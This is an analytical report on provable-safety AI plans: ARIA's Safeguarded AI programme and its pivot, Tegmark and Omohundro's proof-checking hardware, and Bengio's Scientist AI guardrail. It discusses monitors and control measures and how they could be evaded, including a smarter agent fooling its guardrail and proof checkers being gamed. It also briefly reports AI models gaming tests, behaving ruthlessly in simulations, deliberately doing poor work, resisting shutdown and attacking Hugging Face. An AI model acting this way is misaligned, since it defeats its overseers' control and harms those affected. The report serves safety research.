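Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model how secrecy affects such an agreement. Two firms can change speed at any time, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. A disaster becomes possible whenever the leading firm's AI gets ahead of safety research. If the risk is low, keeping pace with safety research isn't stable. If the risk is high enough, racing regardless of the circumstances is no longer an equilibrium. At intermediate risk, both restraint and racing are possible. Fudenberg and Koh then assume that each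 firm sees its rival's progress only after a delay, because companies use new models internally before releasing them. With this delay, joint restraint at intermediate risk survives only if the delay is short enough, since a longer one gives a cheating firm time to build a bigger lead.

There are also more than two players. If ten other developers would each independently hold back with 95 per cent probability, the chance that all of them do is 60 per cent, barely above the 57 per cent that the ten-year example requires. Roussel and colleagues expect extra players to make a moratorium harder to sustain.

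### If a rival could finish in three years

Appendix B omits the date when general AI arrives. The formula for $\alpha$ compares the safe route with unconstrained AI that delivers its full value from the first day. If unconstrained AI is three years away, a racer also has to wait, so a ten-year safe route means seven years of restriction instead of ten. If it is twelve years away, the same route adds no restriction, because the safe systems are ready first. The payoffs depend on the gap between the two dates, so an unchanged safe route becomes less attractive with each year that general AI moves closer.

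A rival that needs only three years is a bigger problem for trust. During the first seven years of a ten-year agreement, any party could start racing in secret and still finish before the safe route did. The others would have at most three years to notice and respond, and a one-year delay in seeing the rival's progress would use up a third of that. A player who stayed safe alone would have almost no chance of winning, so even Dalrymple's 5 per cent looks too high. Setting it to zero raises the confidence needed in the ten-year example only slightly, from 57 to 59 per cent, but that confidence would be much harder to reach.

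Research on shorter races suggests the same conclusion. In the model in *To regulate or not* (2019), developers who ignore safety win when supremacy can be achieved soon. In the simulation games described in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), more realistic play often led to last-minute negotiations between the United States and China, but the two countries usually failed to find terms that satisfied both.

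An agreement would become easier to keep as it went on, provided the work stayed on schedule. With five years left instead of ten, the confidence needed falls from 57 to 40 per cent. If the completion date kept slipping, as the OAA's early milestones did, the temptation to leave would never shrink. Starting late is also dangerous. Fudenberg and Koh find that when safety is far enough behind, the leader races forever, because waiting for safety to catch up would mean giving up too much. A pause at that point also leaves everyone exposed to existing AI, a risk that Dalrymple's game omits.

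Some developers have recently sounded more willing to wait. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slowing AI development so safety research could catch up, and Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support. But ARIA had already stopped relying on an agreement of the kind Dalrymple modelled. In the second version of the programme's thesis, published in May 2026, Nora Ammann, by then the programme's director, wrote that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow had become less likely and that the programme would focus on making society more resilient instead.

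## What did ARIA's Safeguarded AI plan, and what has it changed since?

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme began in mid-2024 with £59 million and ends in December 2027. Dalrymple wanted a demonstration good enough to persuade scientists everywhere that AI with quantitative safety guarantees was a realistic option. He hoped that governments and companies would then agree to use superhuman AI only with such guarantees, which ARIA compared to those people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation. He did not plan to build the OAA itself, for which the budget is far too small.

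### The design of 2024

Dalrymple organised the programme as a reply to three kinds of sceptic. Some believe that nobody can formally specify what it means for a system to be safe in the real world. He planned to show them a modelling language, a proof checker, and software that experts in other fields could use without being mathematicians. Models from different fields would have to fit together, so that a lockdown in an epidemic model would change electricity demand in a grid model.

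Others accept that such specifications might exist but doubt that an AI trained to provably satisfy one could compete with ordinary AI. The machine-learning work was meant to produce a counterexample, a controller with proved safety bounds that still beat uncertified rivals in simulation. A team would adapt frontier models, the most capable general AI models, for the gatekeeper's modelling and proof search. It would also work out how to train controllers that are easy to verify. In one version of this training, the verifier finds situations where the controller breaks the specification, and the trainers add them to the controller's training data.

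The remaining sceptics expect companies to use mainstream AI no matter what the mathematicians achieve. The applications work is meant to counter this objection by getting an organisation to rely on a certified system in practice.

Dalrymple promised a proof of concept in at least one narrow domain by the end of the programme. An AI tool or controller would have to outperform existing operations and be more robust. Full deployment in that domain would also have to have a present value of billions of pounds. His examples were grid balancing, supply chains, clinical trials and mobile phone networks. He wanted problems that are hard because they are complex, not because the science is missing, and that already have a working method to beat. The financial bar is lower than it sounds, because at the interest rate in his game model, a saving of £100 million a year that lasts indefinitely is worth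 about £1.9 billion today.

### Who would get the money, and when

Dalrymple planned to fund theory first. He had meant to fund applications last, but early feedback convinced him that the tool-builders needed to know what users wanted, so he moved the first small application awards to second. Machine learning would come next, followed by the main software.

ARIA chose 22 theory projects, which would together produce a dissertation-length definition of the languages for world models, specifications and certificates. By April 2025 it had also made the first application awards. One went to a team that planned to use PRISM, the modelling language that the OAA's planners had wanted AI to write, to check AI systems that analyse business processes (University of Oxford, 2025). Another team, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built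 mathematical models of what they do.

The largest award, £18 million (almost a third of the budget), would go to one non-profit machine-learning organisation. ARIA paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing full proposals. The main competition was open by late June 2025, when DevelopmentAid's *Safeguarded AI Programme* (2025) listed it.

This organisation would have kept much of its work secret. A recipe for AI that provably follows any specification would also work for someone with a malicious specification, so Dalrymple wanted strict protection against leaks. A diverse board, whose sole mission was to ensure that the benefits to society substantially exceeded the risks, would have decided what to release. But the tools were to be open source from the start, partly because rival countries would need to trust them in order to check each other's certificates.

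### November 2025: no machine-learning team

ARIA never chose the organisation. Dalrymple explained why in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published on 28 November. Every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected, and measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests AI capabilities, were consistent with this. He now expected that general models would soon have many of the abilities the £18 million was meant to fund, even without that money.

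ARIA decided quickly. Shortly before applications closed, Dalrymple told two colleagues that he would more likely than not select nobody. One of them, ARIA's chief technology officer, suggested stopping the competition immediately, and the chief executive agreed.

The reasoning holds up well for writing models and searching for proofs. A specialised team could have spent a year adapting an AI model only to see the next general one overtake it, and the zlib proof came from a general-purpose AI. The reasoning is weaker for the rest of the cancelled work. A better general model does not automatically provide a method for training controllers that are easy to verify, nor does it show that a certified controller can beat its rivals. Those results would have answered the sceptics who doubt that provable safety can compete.

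Recruitment may also have been a problem. In the 2024 thesis, Dalrymple listed as an open question whether the machine-learning work would attract strong enough participants to Britain. He later expected to select nobody, which is consistent with a weak field of applicants, although the reason he gave was that a dedicated team had become less valuable.

ARIA moved the £18 million to the tools and widened their purpose. The tools had been meant for physical systems controlled by software, but would now also cover the verification of software and hardware, groups of AI agents whose work people can audit, and knowledge not yet written down formally. Dalrymple gave two reasons. First, he now expected AI to change society sooner, so the programme needed results sooner, and information technology gives faster feedback than power stations do. Second, AI agents were taking on longer research tasks,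 and people would need better tools to oversee that work.

He hoped that AI companies would train their models on the open-source tools. A proof checker would be harder for the models to fool than a set of tests, and models trained on the tools would then make the tools more useful. This was a big change from 2024, when he had wanted a secure institution to develop these skills privately. The companies would now develop them instead, and the plan no longer included the institution or a board with a duty to society.

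### The verified firewall

Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control once sent their signals over dedicated wires, but many of those connections now run over the internet, where attackers can reach them. A firewall filters messages by a set of rules, and a verified one would come with a proof that it lets through only the messages those rules allow, however an attacker constructs them.

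A firewall has two advantages over a grid controller as a first demonstration. The proof covers only digital behaviour, so it doesn't depend on a model of how often power stations fail together. A firewall also has to withstand attackers, against whom a proof is worth much more than tests. There was a precedent in HACMS, a programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. It built verified flight-control software, including some for a manned helicopter, that expert attackers could not break. Kathleen Fisher, who had led HACMS, was about to become ARIA's chief executive.

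But a firewall would demonstrate much less of Dalrymple's original idea, because it tests whether AI can help prove things about software. The most contested part of the OAA was whether people can write a trustworthy model of the physical world, and a firewall barely tests that.

The firewall has since become one possibility among many. When ARIA invited proposals in May 2026, it gave six examples of suitable targets, and none was called a firewall. The closest was a "control plane" for networks that use WireGuard, a system for encrypted connections between machines. The control plane is the software that decides which devices may find and reach each other. The proof would show that only authorised devices can do so, and that this remains true whenever someone adds a device, changes a key or withdraws access. It would assume that the encryption is secure and that whoever confirms the devices'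 identities can be trusted.

### Early 2026: security before power grids

In early 2026 ARIA also dropped its planned second round of applications, which would have paid for full demonstrations in physical systems. Teams from the first round could finish their projects, and ARIA considered extensions for a few that had done exceptionally well.

ARIA's programme page goes further than the November explanation. The applications were meant to demonstrate a much less risky way to release powerful AI than giving everyone a general-purpose chatbot. This made sense as long as companies might keep their most dangerous models private until such a route existed. ARIA concluded that this hypothesis had proved false, because AI with high-risk uses was already openly available. Faster progress alone might have justified doing the same work more quickly, but a gatekeeper has little effect if people can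 get the same AI without passing through it, so ARIA had a reason to do something else.

### The thesis of May 2026

Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme since before it began, rewrote its thesis after taking over from Dalrymple. These are the main differences.

| | Thesis of 2024 | Thesis of May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | A global consensus that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers | A society better able to withstand attacks and failures |
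| Tools | For modelling and verifying physical systems and the AI that controls them | Also for software, hardware and scientific models, with AI agents as the main users |
| Machine learning | £18 million for one secure organisation | Cancelled, with the money moved to tools |
| Applications | Physical operations such as grids and supply chains | Cybersecurity first, physical systems as the tools mature |
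| Promised result | A proof of concept in at least one narrow domain worth billions of pounds | Credible demonstrations on important systems, and a toolkit that others can build on |

The financial ambition has hardly changed. Ammann looks for applications worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year, which also adds up to billions over the long run. But the largest benefits are now supposed to arrive later. She expects other people to build the most important applications after the programme ends, so the programme could meet its own goals in 2027 without a certified AI running anything physical.

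Ammann also relies on AI more than Dalrymple did in 2024. His design assumed that the AI might be hostile and that the proof checker would catch it. She keeps the checker but observes that how much useful work people can get from AI agents still depends on how aligned and reliable the agents are. She lists whether frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030 as an open question. An agent that cannot get a false proof past the checker could still write a misleading specification or deliberately do poor work.

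*From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (Ammann, 2026) argues for starting with cybersecurity. AI can now find flaws that human experts missed for decades, and it helps attackers and defenders about equally. But defenders also have to install each fix on old systems that they cannot easily switch off. Each fix removes only one flaw, while a proof can rule out a whole class of them. Ammann compares the work needed to the preparations for the year 2000, when thousands of teams repaired software before its date problem could cause a disaster, although the deadline this time is unknown.

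In its call for proposals, ARIA argues that defenders should be able to defeat "pure cyber" attacks completely, meaning those carried out only by sending data to a machine. If a machine were proven to behave only as intended, attackers would have no flaw to exploit. The definition excludes deceiving staff, tampering with suppliers, badly configured systems and physical side channels, such as a chip's power use revealing its secrets. ARIA attributes 30 to 40 per cent of the total cost of cyberattacks to pure cyber. Even perfect verification would therefore leave most of the losses in place, although saving 30 per cent of several trillion pounds a year would still be an enormous benefit. Ammann acknowledges that writing the right specification for a real system remains hard.

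### What has happened since May

ARIA planned to support three to six teams of builders and one team of attackers with £20 million. By November 2026 it was funding eight projects with £22 million, more than a third of the programme's budget. Their targets range from software that contains AI agents to code that runs on millions of Android devices. ARIA is still accepting applications and reviews them every quarter, so more teams may join.

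The call sets out eight-week cycles. In each, the builders spend six weeks making and verifying a component, the attackers spend a week trying to break it, and everyone spends the last week studying the results and choosing a harder target. There is time for eight cycles at most between the planned start on 1 September 2026 and the end of November 2027. The first would have finished in late October 2026, but in November ARIA's programme page still gave no results from the attackers. A successful attack on a verified component would show which of the proof's assumptions was wrong. ARIA requires every team to publish its specifications and proofs so that outsiders can check the work.

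By September 2026, ARIA's *Funded projects* listed at least seven of the 22 theory projects as closed, including the one led by Vanessa Kosoy, whose mathematics of uncertainty was central to the OAA. These closures don't necessarily mean the projects failed. Short research grants end anyway, and Ammann's thesis still calls for models that can represent the kind of uncertainty Kosoy studies.

### Why Dalrymple changed his mind

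While the programme was changing, Dalrymple was revising his view of whether guarantees could arrive in time. DigiconAsia's *UK AI expert warns of accelerating safety risks* (2026), published on 7 January, reports a *Guardian* interview he gave while still running a programme to produce guarantees. He warned that the world might not have time to deal with the risks, because commercial pressure could lead companies to deploy powerful AI before the science of safety caught up. He said governments should not assume that advanced AI would be reliable, and recommended monitoring and restrictions because perfect guarantees of reliability might come too late.

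Dalrymple also predicted that by late 2026 AI could automate a full day's worth of research and development. That soon looked cautious, at least for programming. Ammann's thesis cites an April 2026 test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit, a job that would have taken human engineers 2 to 17 weeks. Rebuilding an existing program is easier to define and check than open-ended research, but the job was still much longer than the day Dalrymple predicted.

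Dalrymple handed the programme to Ammann in the spring and became its technical adviser. According to ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026), programme directors usually serve only three years, to create urgency, and Dalrymple had served almost three. The handover appeared routine, although ARIA can extend an appointment by two years and Dalrymple had announced on 1 April a different approach to AI safety, which he calls "Alignment with Awakening".

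In his July 2026 interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Dalrymple said that everything he did from 2022 until 2025 rested on the premise that researchers would develop a safe way to use AI, and that international coordination would then make everyone with enough computing power follow it. He no longer believed this coordination would happen. At the end of 2025, Reuters had reported a huge Chinese effort to end the country's dependence on ASML, the Dutch company whose machines are needed to make the most advanced chips. Dalrymple thinks this effort rules out any agreement to slow down, whether or not it succeeds, because China's leaders have good enough reason to believe it will.

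He added that governments and companies have become less worried about catastrophe since 2024, and that some would now rather race than have everyone slow down. This goes further than his 2024 game, in which both players did better by holding back together, however small the risk of an accident, given a ten-year safe route and his other numbers. He still considers a narrower deal feasible, in which the United States and China would both restrict the most capable models to vetted organisations but could continue racing.

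#### Five to ten years, or thirty to sixty

In this interview, Dalrymple recalled his disagreement with Connor Leahy, who he said had also called the project completely hopeless. Both men's figures were for the OAA, not for guaranteed-safe AI in general.

Counting from 2022, Leahy's range runs from 2052 to 2082. Its low end, 30 years, is twice the 15-year limit in Dalrymple's later thesis, beyond which a joint promise to wait would collapse. Dalrymple's own estimate fell within that limit. By Leahy's estimate, the OAA would have failed as a strategy even if every theorem eventually turned out to be provable.

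The disagreement between Dalrymple and Leahy remains unresolved. Dalrymple has not adopted Leahy's view of the work, but his own estimate of five to ten years is now too late because the deadline has moved earlier. If ARIA delivers useful tools at the end of 2027, that will only partly support his position, because his estimate was for a plan to end the acute risk period, which would also need an audited model of much of the world and certified systems operating inside it.

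#### A safe box and a friendlier AI

He still thinks the engineering could work if people had the time. A superintelligence could sit inside a secure container and receive only problems with a single correct answer, such as designing a mask with a given cost, weight and efficiency. Many masks might meet those requirements, so people would add perhaps 50 ranked tiebreakers, such as the smoothest shape. The AI would then have to prove that its design was the single best one, which would leave it no freedom to hide a message or a trap in the result.

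He estimates that 5 to 12 per cent of GDP comes from tasks that people could specify this tightly. His 2024 thesis required the safe route to yield more than 5 per cent of the value of unconstrained AI. That is a slightly different measure, but close enough to compare, and the low end of his new estimate only just reaches the old minimum.

He also changed his mind because he has become much more optimistic about AI itself. He now puts the chance of catastrophe below 5 per cent. He has long asked new models questions meant to test their wisdom, and in 2025 their answers began to impress him. He thinks this is because models absorb a general sense of good and bad from human writing. He believes that training a model to judge its own behaviour against written principles strengthens that sense, while rewarding it for passing automatic checks can teach it to deceive.

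This fits awkwardly with his proposal, eight months earlier, that AI companies train their models against proof checkers. He might answer that the damage comes from checks a model can game, and that a proof checker is very hard to game, though the recent faults in Lean's kernel show that it is possible.

Dalrymple's optimism is difficult for others to assess because he says his evidence is so empirical that he cannot transfer it. He recommends that people talk to the models and judge for themselves. The interviewer pointed out that Claude, which many people regard as the best-aligned model, behaves ruthlessly in business simulations run by Andon Labs. Dalrymple blamed a training technique that he thinks teaches Claude to treat tests as games in which breaking the rules is fine. If he is right, a training choice can produce bad behaviour in a model he considers basically good. The interview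 appeared in the same month that agents built on an OpenAI model attacked Hugging Face.

In his new plan, Dalrymple expects rogue AI to exist and wants a coalition of aligned AIs to keep it from causing a catastrophe. The members would need to prove things to each other, such as that a piece of software does only what its maker claims, and he sees the programme's tools as the way to do that. In 2022 the plan was for humans to use proofs because they couldn't trust AI. By 2026 he expected AIs to be the main users, and most of the safety in his plan came from having plenty of aligned AIs.

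### Adaptation or retreat?

There is a good case that ARIA simply adapted. The core of the programme, a language for models and specifications with a checker whose results don't depend on trusting the AI, has survived every change, and the teams building it kept their contracts, funding and objectives. ARIA avoided spending £18 million on abilities that general models were about to acquire. Cybersecurity is urgent, and attackers will test the results within weeks instead of years. Dalrymple's original thesis already included resilience, in the form of defending civilisation against rogue AI. Ammann still intends to move on to grids, transport and medical devices, and ARIA's programme page still lists grid balancing among possible demonstrations.

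The change can be seen as a retreat from answering the sceptics Dalrymple had in mind in 2024. The tools might still convince those who say that nobody can specify safety in the real world. But ARIA cancelled the competition to choose a team that would show certified AI competing with ordinary AI, and the funding round that would have put such a system to work in a physical operation. The cybersecurity projects may well produce components that organisations use every day, but these will mostly be conventional software that an AI helped to write and prove correct. That is valuable, but it differs from a proof about how an AI will behave in the world.

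The example target in the May call that comes closest to the original gatekeeper is a verified system that forces everything an AI produces, including its instructions to other software, through a series of checks before any of it can take effect. The proof would show that no output can bypass the checks, but ARIA deliberately leaves out whether the checks themselves are correct. In 2024, the proof was supposed to bound the probability that the AI's actions would harm someone.

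Cancelling the machine-learning competition in November 2025 was an "adaptation" in that it changed who would build part of the system. The 2026 changes are harder to call that, because dropping the physical demonstrations and the hoped-for consensus changed what the system was for. That may have been the right decision, since a demonstration designed to win over governments is of little use if they won't agree whatever it shows. But the programme no longer has a route to the outcome Dalrymple wanted in 2024, in which everyone with dangerous computing power uses it only inside systems with guarantees.

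The smaller goal of a certified AI in one physical domain is still possible, but time is short. Ammann has left open whether to hold another call for applications in 2027. The cybersecurity call allowed more than three months between opening and the start of work. On a similar schedule, a call in January 2027 would let a team start on a grid controller in about April. Dalrymple doesn't expect the tools the team would use to be useful until the end of that year, when the programme finishes.

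## What timing do other provable-safety plans assume?

Other plans for proving AI safe differ from ARIA's in what they need from general AI. Some of the work is meant to protect people from general AI, so it has to be finished before general AI arrives and can run out of time. Other work relies on general AI, or something close to it, to do most of the labour. This work has no such deadline, but it depends on the new AI's owners using the AI for safety before they do anything riskier with it.

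The main plans outside ARIA come from three people who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, want to replace risky software and hardware with versions that come with proofs of safety. Yoshua Bengio, who won computing's Turing Award in 2018, wants to train an AI that makes honest predictions and has no goals. In June 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to build it.

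### Hardware that runs only proved software

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) proposed that powerful computers should run only programs that come with a proof that they comply with agreed rules. The operating system would check each proof once and store the result. AI could write the programs and the proofs, but people would write the checker and, with AI's help, the rules. The same principle would apply to machines that act in the physical world. If terrorists used AI to design a virus, a DNA synthesiser would not make it without a proof of safety, and drones would not take off to spread it.

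Tegmark and Omohundro would first secure nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories, then AI chips, the factories that make them and their supply chains. This work has to come before general AI, since they expected every general AI to hack about as well as the best human hackers. Securing the chips could also provide more time. One of their ideas is a chip that stops working without a steady supply of digital tokens, which would let a regulator slow an AI project or shut it down.

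They gave no date, saying only that all this would "soon" be technically feasible. But they cited forecasts from the platform Metaculus that put general AI in 2027 or 2032, depending on the definition. By those forecasts, the world had four to nine years to secure its most dangerous facilities.

Their optimism came from expecting AI to do the proving. Human experts had verified seL4, the core of an operating system, but only with enormous effort. Tegmark and Omohundro pointed out that finding a proof is a search problem, and that the number of candidates grows exponentially with the proof's length. Splitting a proof into two halves therefore saves a huge amount of work:

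$$2^n + 2^n \ll 2^{2n}$$

With *n* = 20, searching for the two halves of the proof separately involves about 2 million candidates, while searching for the whole proof at once involves about a trillion. Language models looked promising because they can suggest where to split the proof.

They responded to the objection that full automation would take decades by saying that most AI researchers had recently thought the same about what GPT-4 could do. The zlib proof shows that their prediction has held up well for software. It is a weaker argument that the tools will arrive in time, because surprisingly fast progress also brings general AI closer. The plan needs a period in which AI can prove software correct but cannot yet break into everything that remains unproved. The zlib proof and the attack on Hugging Face both became public in 2026, so that period may have been very short.

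They also argued that the work is urgent because any system without a proof is open to attack. Their reasoning was that if no proof of a safety property exists, there must be some way to violate it, and a powerful AI may find it. This is sound for a precisely modelled computer, but it doesn't apply when a proof exists that nobody has found yet. When general AI arrives, most systems will lack proofs because nobody has worked on them, and some of those systems will still be hard to break. A partly finished programme would therefore be worth more than the argument implies.

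Hardware is the slower half of Tegmark and Omohundro's plan. In 2023 they left 13 problems for others to solve, including a general theory of provably compliant hardware. Chips already in use will run programs without proofs. The last step on their path is a global industry standard, which AI cannot simply write and check.

### An AI that writes down what it knows

A neural network stores what it has learned in billions of numbers that are very hard to reason about formally. Tegmark and Omohundro wanted to turn that knowledge into ordinary code and run the code instead of the network. They expected little loss of performance because they thought networks are special in how they learn, not in how they run after training.

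They described two ways to do this. A network could write out its own knowledge, as a physicist writes down the laws of motion. But humans are the only species that does this fairly well, so the network might need to be at least as capable as a general AI. They acknowledged that some researchers would consider that too late. Alternatively, a second AI could study the network's internal workings, an approach called mechanistic interpretability. This could begin earlier, although they expected the big advances to come once powerful AI did the studying.

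Two years later, Tegmark presented the same dependence on advanced AI as an advantage. In *Provably Safe AI*, a short talk from November 2025, Tegmark (2025) conjectured that the share of its knowledge a network can export grows with its intelligence. Cats can't write code, people can write down a modest part of what they know, and an AI near superintelligence should be very good at it. He therefore proposed that developers never deploy their most powerful networks. They would use the networks to discover algorithms and write verified programs, and release only the programs.

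His evidence supports a slightly different claim, that AI was getting much better at writing code proved to meet a specification supplied by a person, with success rates as high as 82 per cent in one programming language. That doesn't measure how much of a network's own knowledge AI can extract into a program. His example was a new method for flying a rocket to the space station, where engineers can define a successful flight precisely. It is much harder to specify what a program must do when it is extracted from a network that is good at negotiating or at spotting a sick child.

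Even if the conjecture is right, the dangerous network has to exist before the safe code. Its owners would have to keep it from acting in the world while it wrote the code, and their competitors would have to be willing to wait too. Tegmark said people could get most of what they want from controllable AI if they took their time. So the research for his approach doesn't have to be finished before general AI arrives, but the approach needs the kind of restraint that Dalrymple no longer expects.

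Tegmark's group is also working with the Beneficial AI Foundation on a nearer-term project, building open-source tools for verified code. In the talk, he said they were verifying Signal and that it would be the first formally verified messaging app. He gave no completion date, but outsiders could easily confirm success by running the proof checker and reading the specification.

### Guarantees that arrive in pieces

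*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) was more cautious than the 2023 proposal, although Tegmark and Omohundro co-wrote both. The 2023 paper had called provable safety the only path to controllable general AI. The 2024 paper described it as part of a portfolio and allowed that other methods might also provide guarantees.

They tied their timing to Anthropic's AI Safety Levels instead of calendar years. ASL-3 covers AI that substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse or has some low-level autonomy, and they took ASL-4 and above to mean roughly human-level and superhuman AI. Since nobody knew when AI would reach each level, they wanted an "anytime" portfolio, named after algorithms that have a usable answer ready whenever someone stops them. Developers would work on low-effort tests and ambitious proofs at the same time, and use the strongest methods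 available when each level arrived.

Verification is the part of the plan that Dalrymple and colleagues most clearly expected to finish before general AI. They thought an AI below ASL-4 might do much of the proving nearly as well as an expert. It would learn only mathematics and computer science and interact only with a proof checker, so it would know little about the outside world and have few opportunities to seek power. One model would translate informal mathematics into formal statements, another would try to prove them, and both would train on the successes. The researchers thought a complete version might be possible "in the coming years".

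The ability arrived about as fast as they hoped, but in general-purpose models such as the one that verified zlib. These models encode a great deal of information about the outside world, so the containment argument no longer applies.

Dalrymple and colleagues also expected AI to help with specifications by proposing them, criticising them and finding cases where two candidates conflict. They were hopeful about world models too, arguing that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, then a sufficiently accurate model of the world must be possible. That may be true, but the dangerous AI could have such a model inside its network years before anyone has one that people can read and audit.

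Their discussion of partial guarantees has held up best. They said that verified cybersecurity, remote kill switches, trustworthy sensors and chips that work only in permitted places might be feasible even if the most ambitious proposals failed. ARIA's current programme is much closer to this list than to the OAA. These tools would remain useful after general AI arrived, because a cleverer AI can't make a valid proof false. But they would leave a lot uncovered. For example, a proof that a chip works only in one country doesn't limit what an AI does with it there.

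A guarantee can also be partial in time. A developer could certify a system for a limited period and switch to a safe backup if it failed its next check. Suppose the world model has at most a probability $\varepsilon$ of being wrong on any day. A system that has a proof of safety relative to that model should then stay safe for $n$ days with a probability of at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

If $\varepsilon$ is one in a thousand, that is 97 per cent for a month but only 69 per cent for a year. Renewing the certificate every month gives engineers 12 chances a year to correct the model, though it doesn't remove the risk. Shorter periods also make the proof easier to find, so short-term guarantees could arrive earlier than permanent ones.

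### Bengio's honest predictor

Bengio's proposal, Scientist AI, is built around a predictor that estimates the probability that a statement is true. Today's language models learn to imitate what people write and then to give answers that people like. Bengio thinks both stages of training give them goals that nobody chose, such as avoiding shutdown.

His alternative changes the data and the aim of training. Software would label most text as a record that somebody made a claim. A much smaller set, including checked proofs and the outputs of computer programs, would count as fact. If many people wrote that the Earth is flat, the predictor would look for the best explanation of why they wrote it, which is probably not that the Earth is flat. In symbols, for a statement $y$, a context $x$ and the training data $D$, the predictor's answer $Q$ should approximate the probability that ideal reasoning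 would give:

$$Q(y \mid x) \approx P(y \mid x, D)$$

Training never rewards the predictor for what happens after someone uses its answers. Bengio wants it to have no preference about the outcomes it predicts, just as a weather model has none about rain.

Its first job would be as a guardrail for other AI systems. Before an AI takes an action, the guardrail would ask the predictor how likely harm is if the action goes ahead ($p_1$) and if it doesn't ($p_0$). It would block the action if the increase, measured in log-odds, exceeded a threshold $\alpha$:

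$$\ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} > \alpha$$

For example, if an action raised the chance of harm from 0.1 to 1 per cent, the left side would be about 2.3. A threshold of 2 would block the action, and a threshold of 3 would allow it. Bengio thinks society should decide the threshold.

In July 2026 LawZero released the mathematical case for the design in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, training is very unlikely to produce a predictor that remains dangerous behind the guardrail. To cause serious harm, a predictor would have to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions. Very few possible predictors do that, and nothing in the training favours them. As a toy example, if a disaster needed 40 independent underestimates and each had an even chance of occurring,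 the probability of all 40 would be about one in a trillion.

That illustration depends on the assumption of independence. A neural network uses the same internal features for many questions, so a single flaw could distort many answers at once. Bengio and colleagues argue that dangerous patterns are nevertheless rare, but this is one of the assumptions that need to be tested, and they propose experiments to do so. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee.

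This proof also differs from a certificate for a grid controller because it concerns a training method, not the finished system, and no small program can check whether real training satisfies its assumptions. It doesn't cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes due to missing data, or larger agents built around the predictor. Bengio and colleagues describe what the labelling software must achieve but don't supply a finished algorithm. Dalrymple and colleagues counted an earlier version of Bengio's plan as a central example of guaranteed-safe AI, but it is a borderline case under the definition.

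### LawZero's schedule and money

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, recorded in April 2026, Bengio said the work was "not something that's going to take a decade" because the design reuses existing networks, training methods and most existing data. The theory paper was due first, followed by the labelling software and a small guardrail. He expected the next year or two to be mostly engineering. He considers an agent built on the same principles the most ambitious part, and said it might take "more years than months". According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published in November 2026, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

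The 2026 results are therefore theoretical, apart from some early experiments that exposed a practical problem. LawZero wants to show that its training makes a model more honest without making it less capable. But when its researchers gave publicly available models a little extra training, whatever the data, most of the models scored worse on standard tests. Bengio suspects that the models' makers had tailored their training too closely to those tests. So LawZero needs another way to tell whether its method makes models less capable.

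Funding is less of an obstacle than it was. LawZero (2025) announced a grant from the Gates Foundation in August 2025, and Bengio said in April 2026 that LawZero had raised about US$35 million from philanthropy. In September 2026, Canada and Germany committed up to C$300 million to LawZero (LawZero, 2026), more than double the budget of ARIA's programme. The money will help pay for a Berlin office and a partnership to provide computing power in Canada, according to *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (Soltys, 2026).

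That should be enough for a proof of concept, but Bengio thinks training a full-scale model from scratch would cost billions. LawZero can produce a capable guardrail fairly quickly by giving an existing model extra training, so this version is the most likely to be ready in time, but the mathematical guarantee doesn't apply to it. The guarantee requires training from scratch, and the models LawZero can afford to train that way, with fewer than 10 billion parameters, would be far weaker than the systems they need to monitor. Bengio hopes that results from both approaches will persuade companies or governments to pay for a version that is both capable and guaranteed.

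### Could Scientist AI arrive too late?

Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for 80,000 Hours, reports that critics worry Scientist AI may come too late to matter, because frontier AI is advancing so fast and costs so much to match. Bengio replied that he cannot accept even a 1 per cent chance that everyone dies, so he considers the approach worth trying even with no guarantee that it will be ready in time. He sees no better path at present, and thinks it would be foolish to rely entirely on companies patching their current models.

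This is a good reason to fund the work, but it doesn't answer the objection. Bengio's practical points answer it better. Companies could add a guardrail to existing products without changing how they build AI. He expects the first customers to be in fields where mistakes are expensive, and he hopes that a group of middle-sized countries will pay for the larger models if the leading companies are too busy competing.

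The biggest problem with timing may be that a guardrail has to keep up with the AI it guards. Bengio acknowledges that an agent much smarter than its guardrail could find situations in which the guardrail wrongly approves a harmful action. It would help that the predictor can refuse to approve an action when its answer is uncertain. His fuller solution is to use a single network as both agent and guardrail, so that neither is smarter than the other, but that is part of his plan for the agent, which may take years. A guardrail demonstrated in 2027 could be useful against that year's AI but inadequate by 2029.

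Wiblin also questioned whether to aim for a guarantee, since a rough method that improves humanity's chances by 40 percentage points does four times as much good as a perfect method that removes a remaining 10 per cent risk. Bengio answered that people should pursue both. He has moved some way towards the rough approach. He now puts the guardrail first and is willing to test versions without the guarantee, while using the theory to decide which shortcuts are acceptable.

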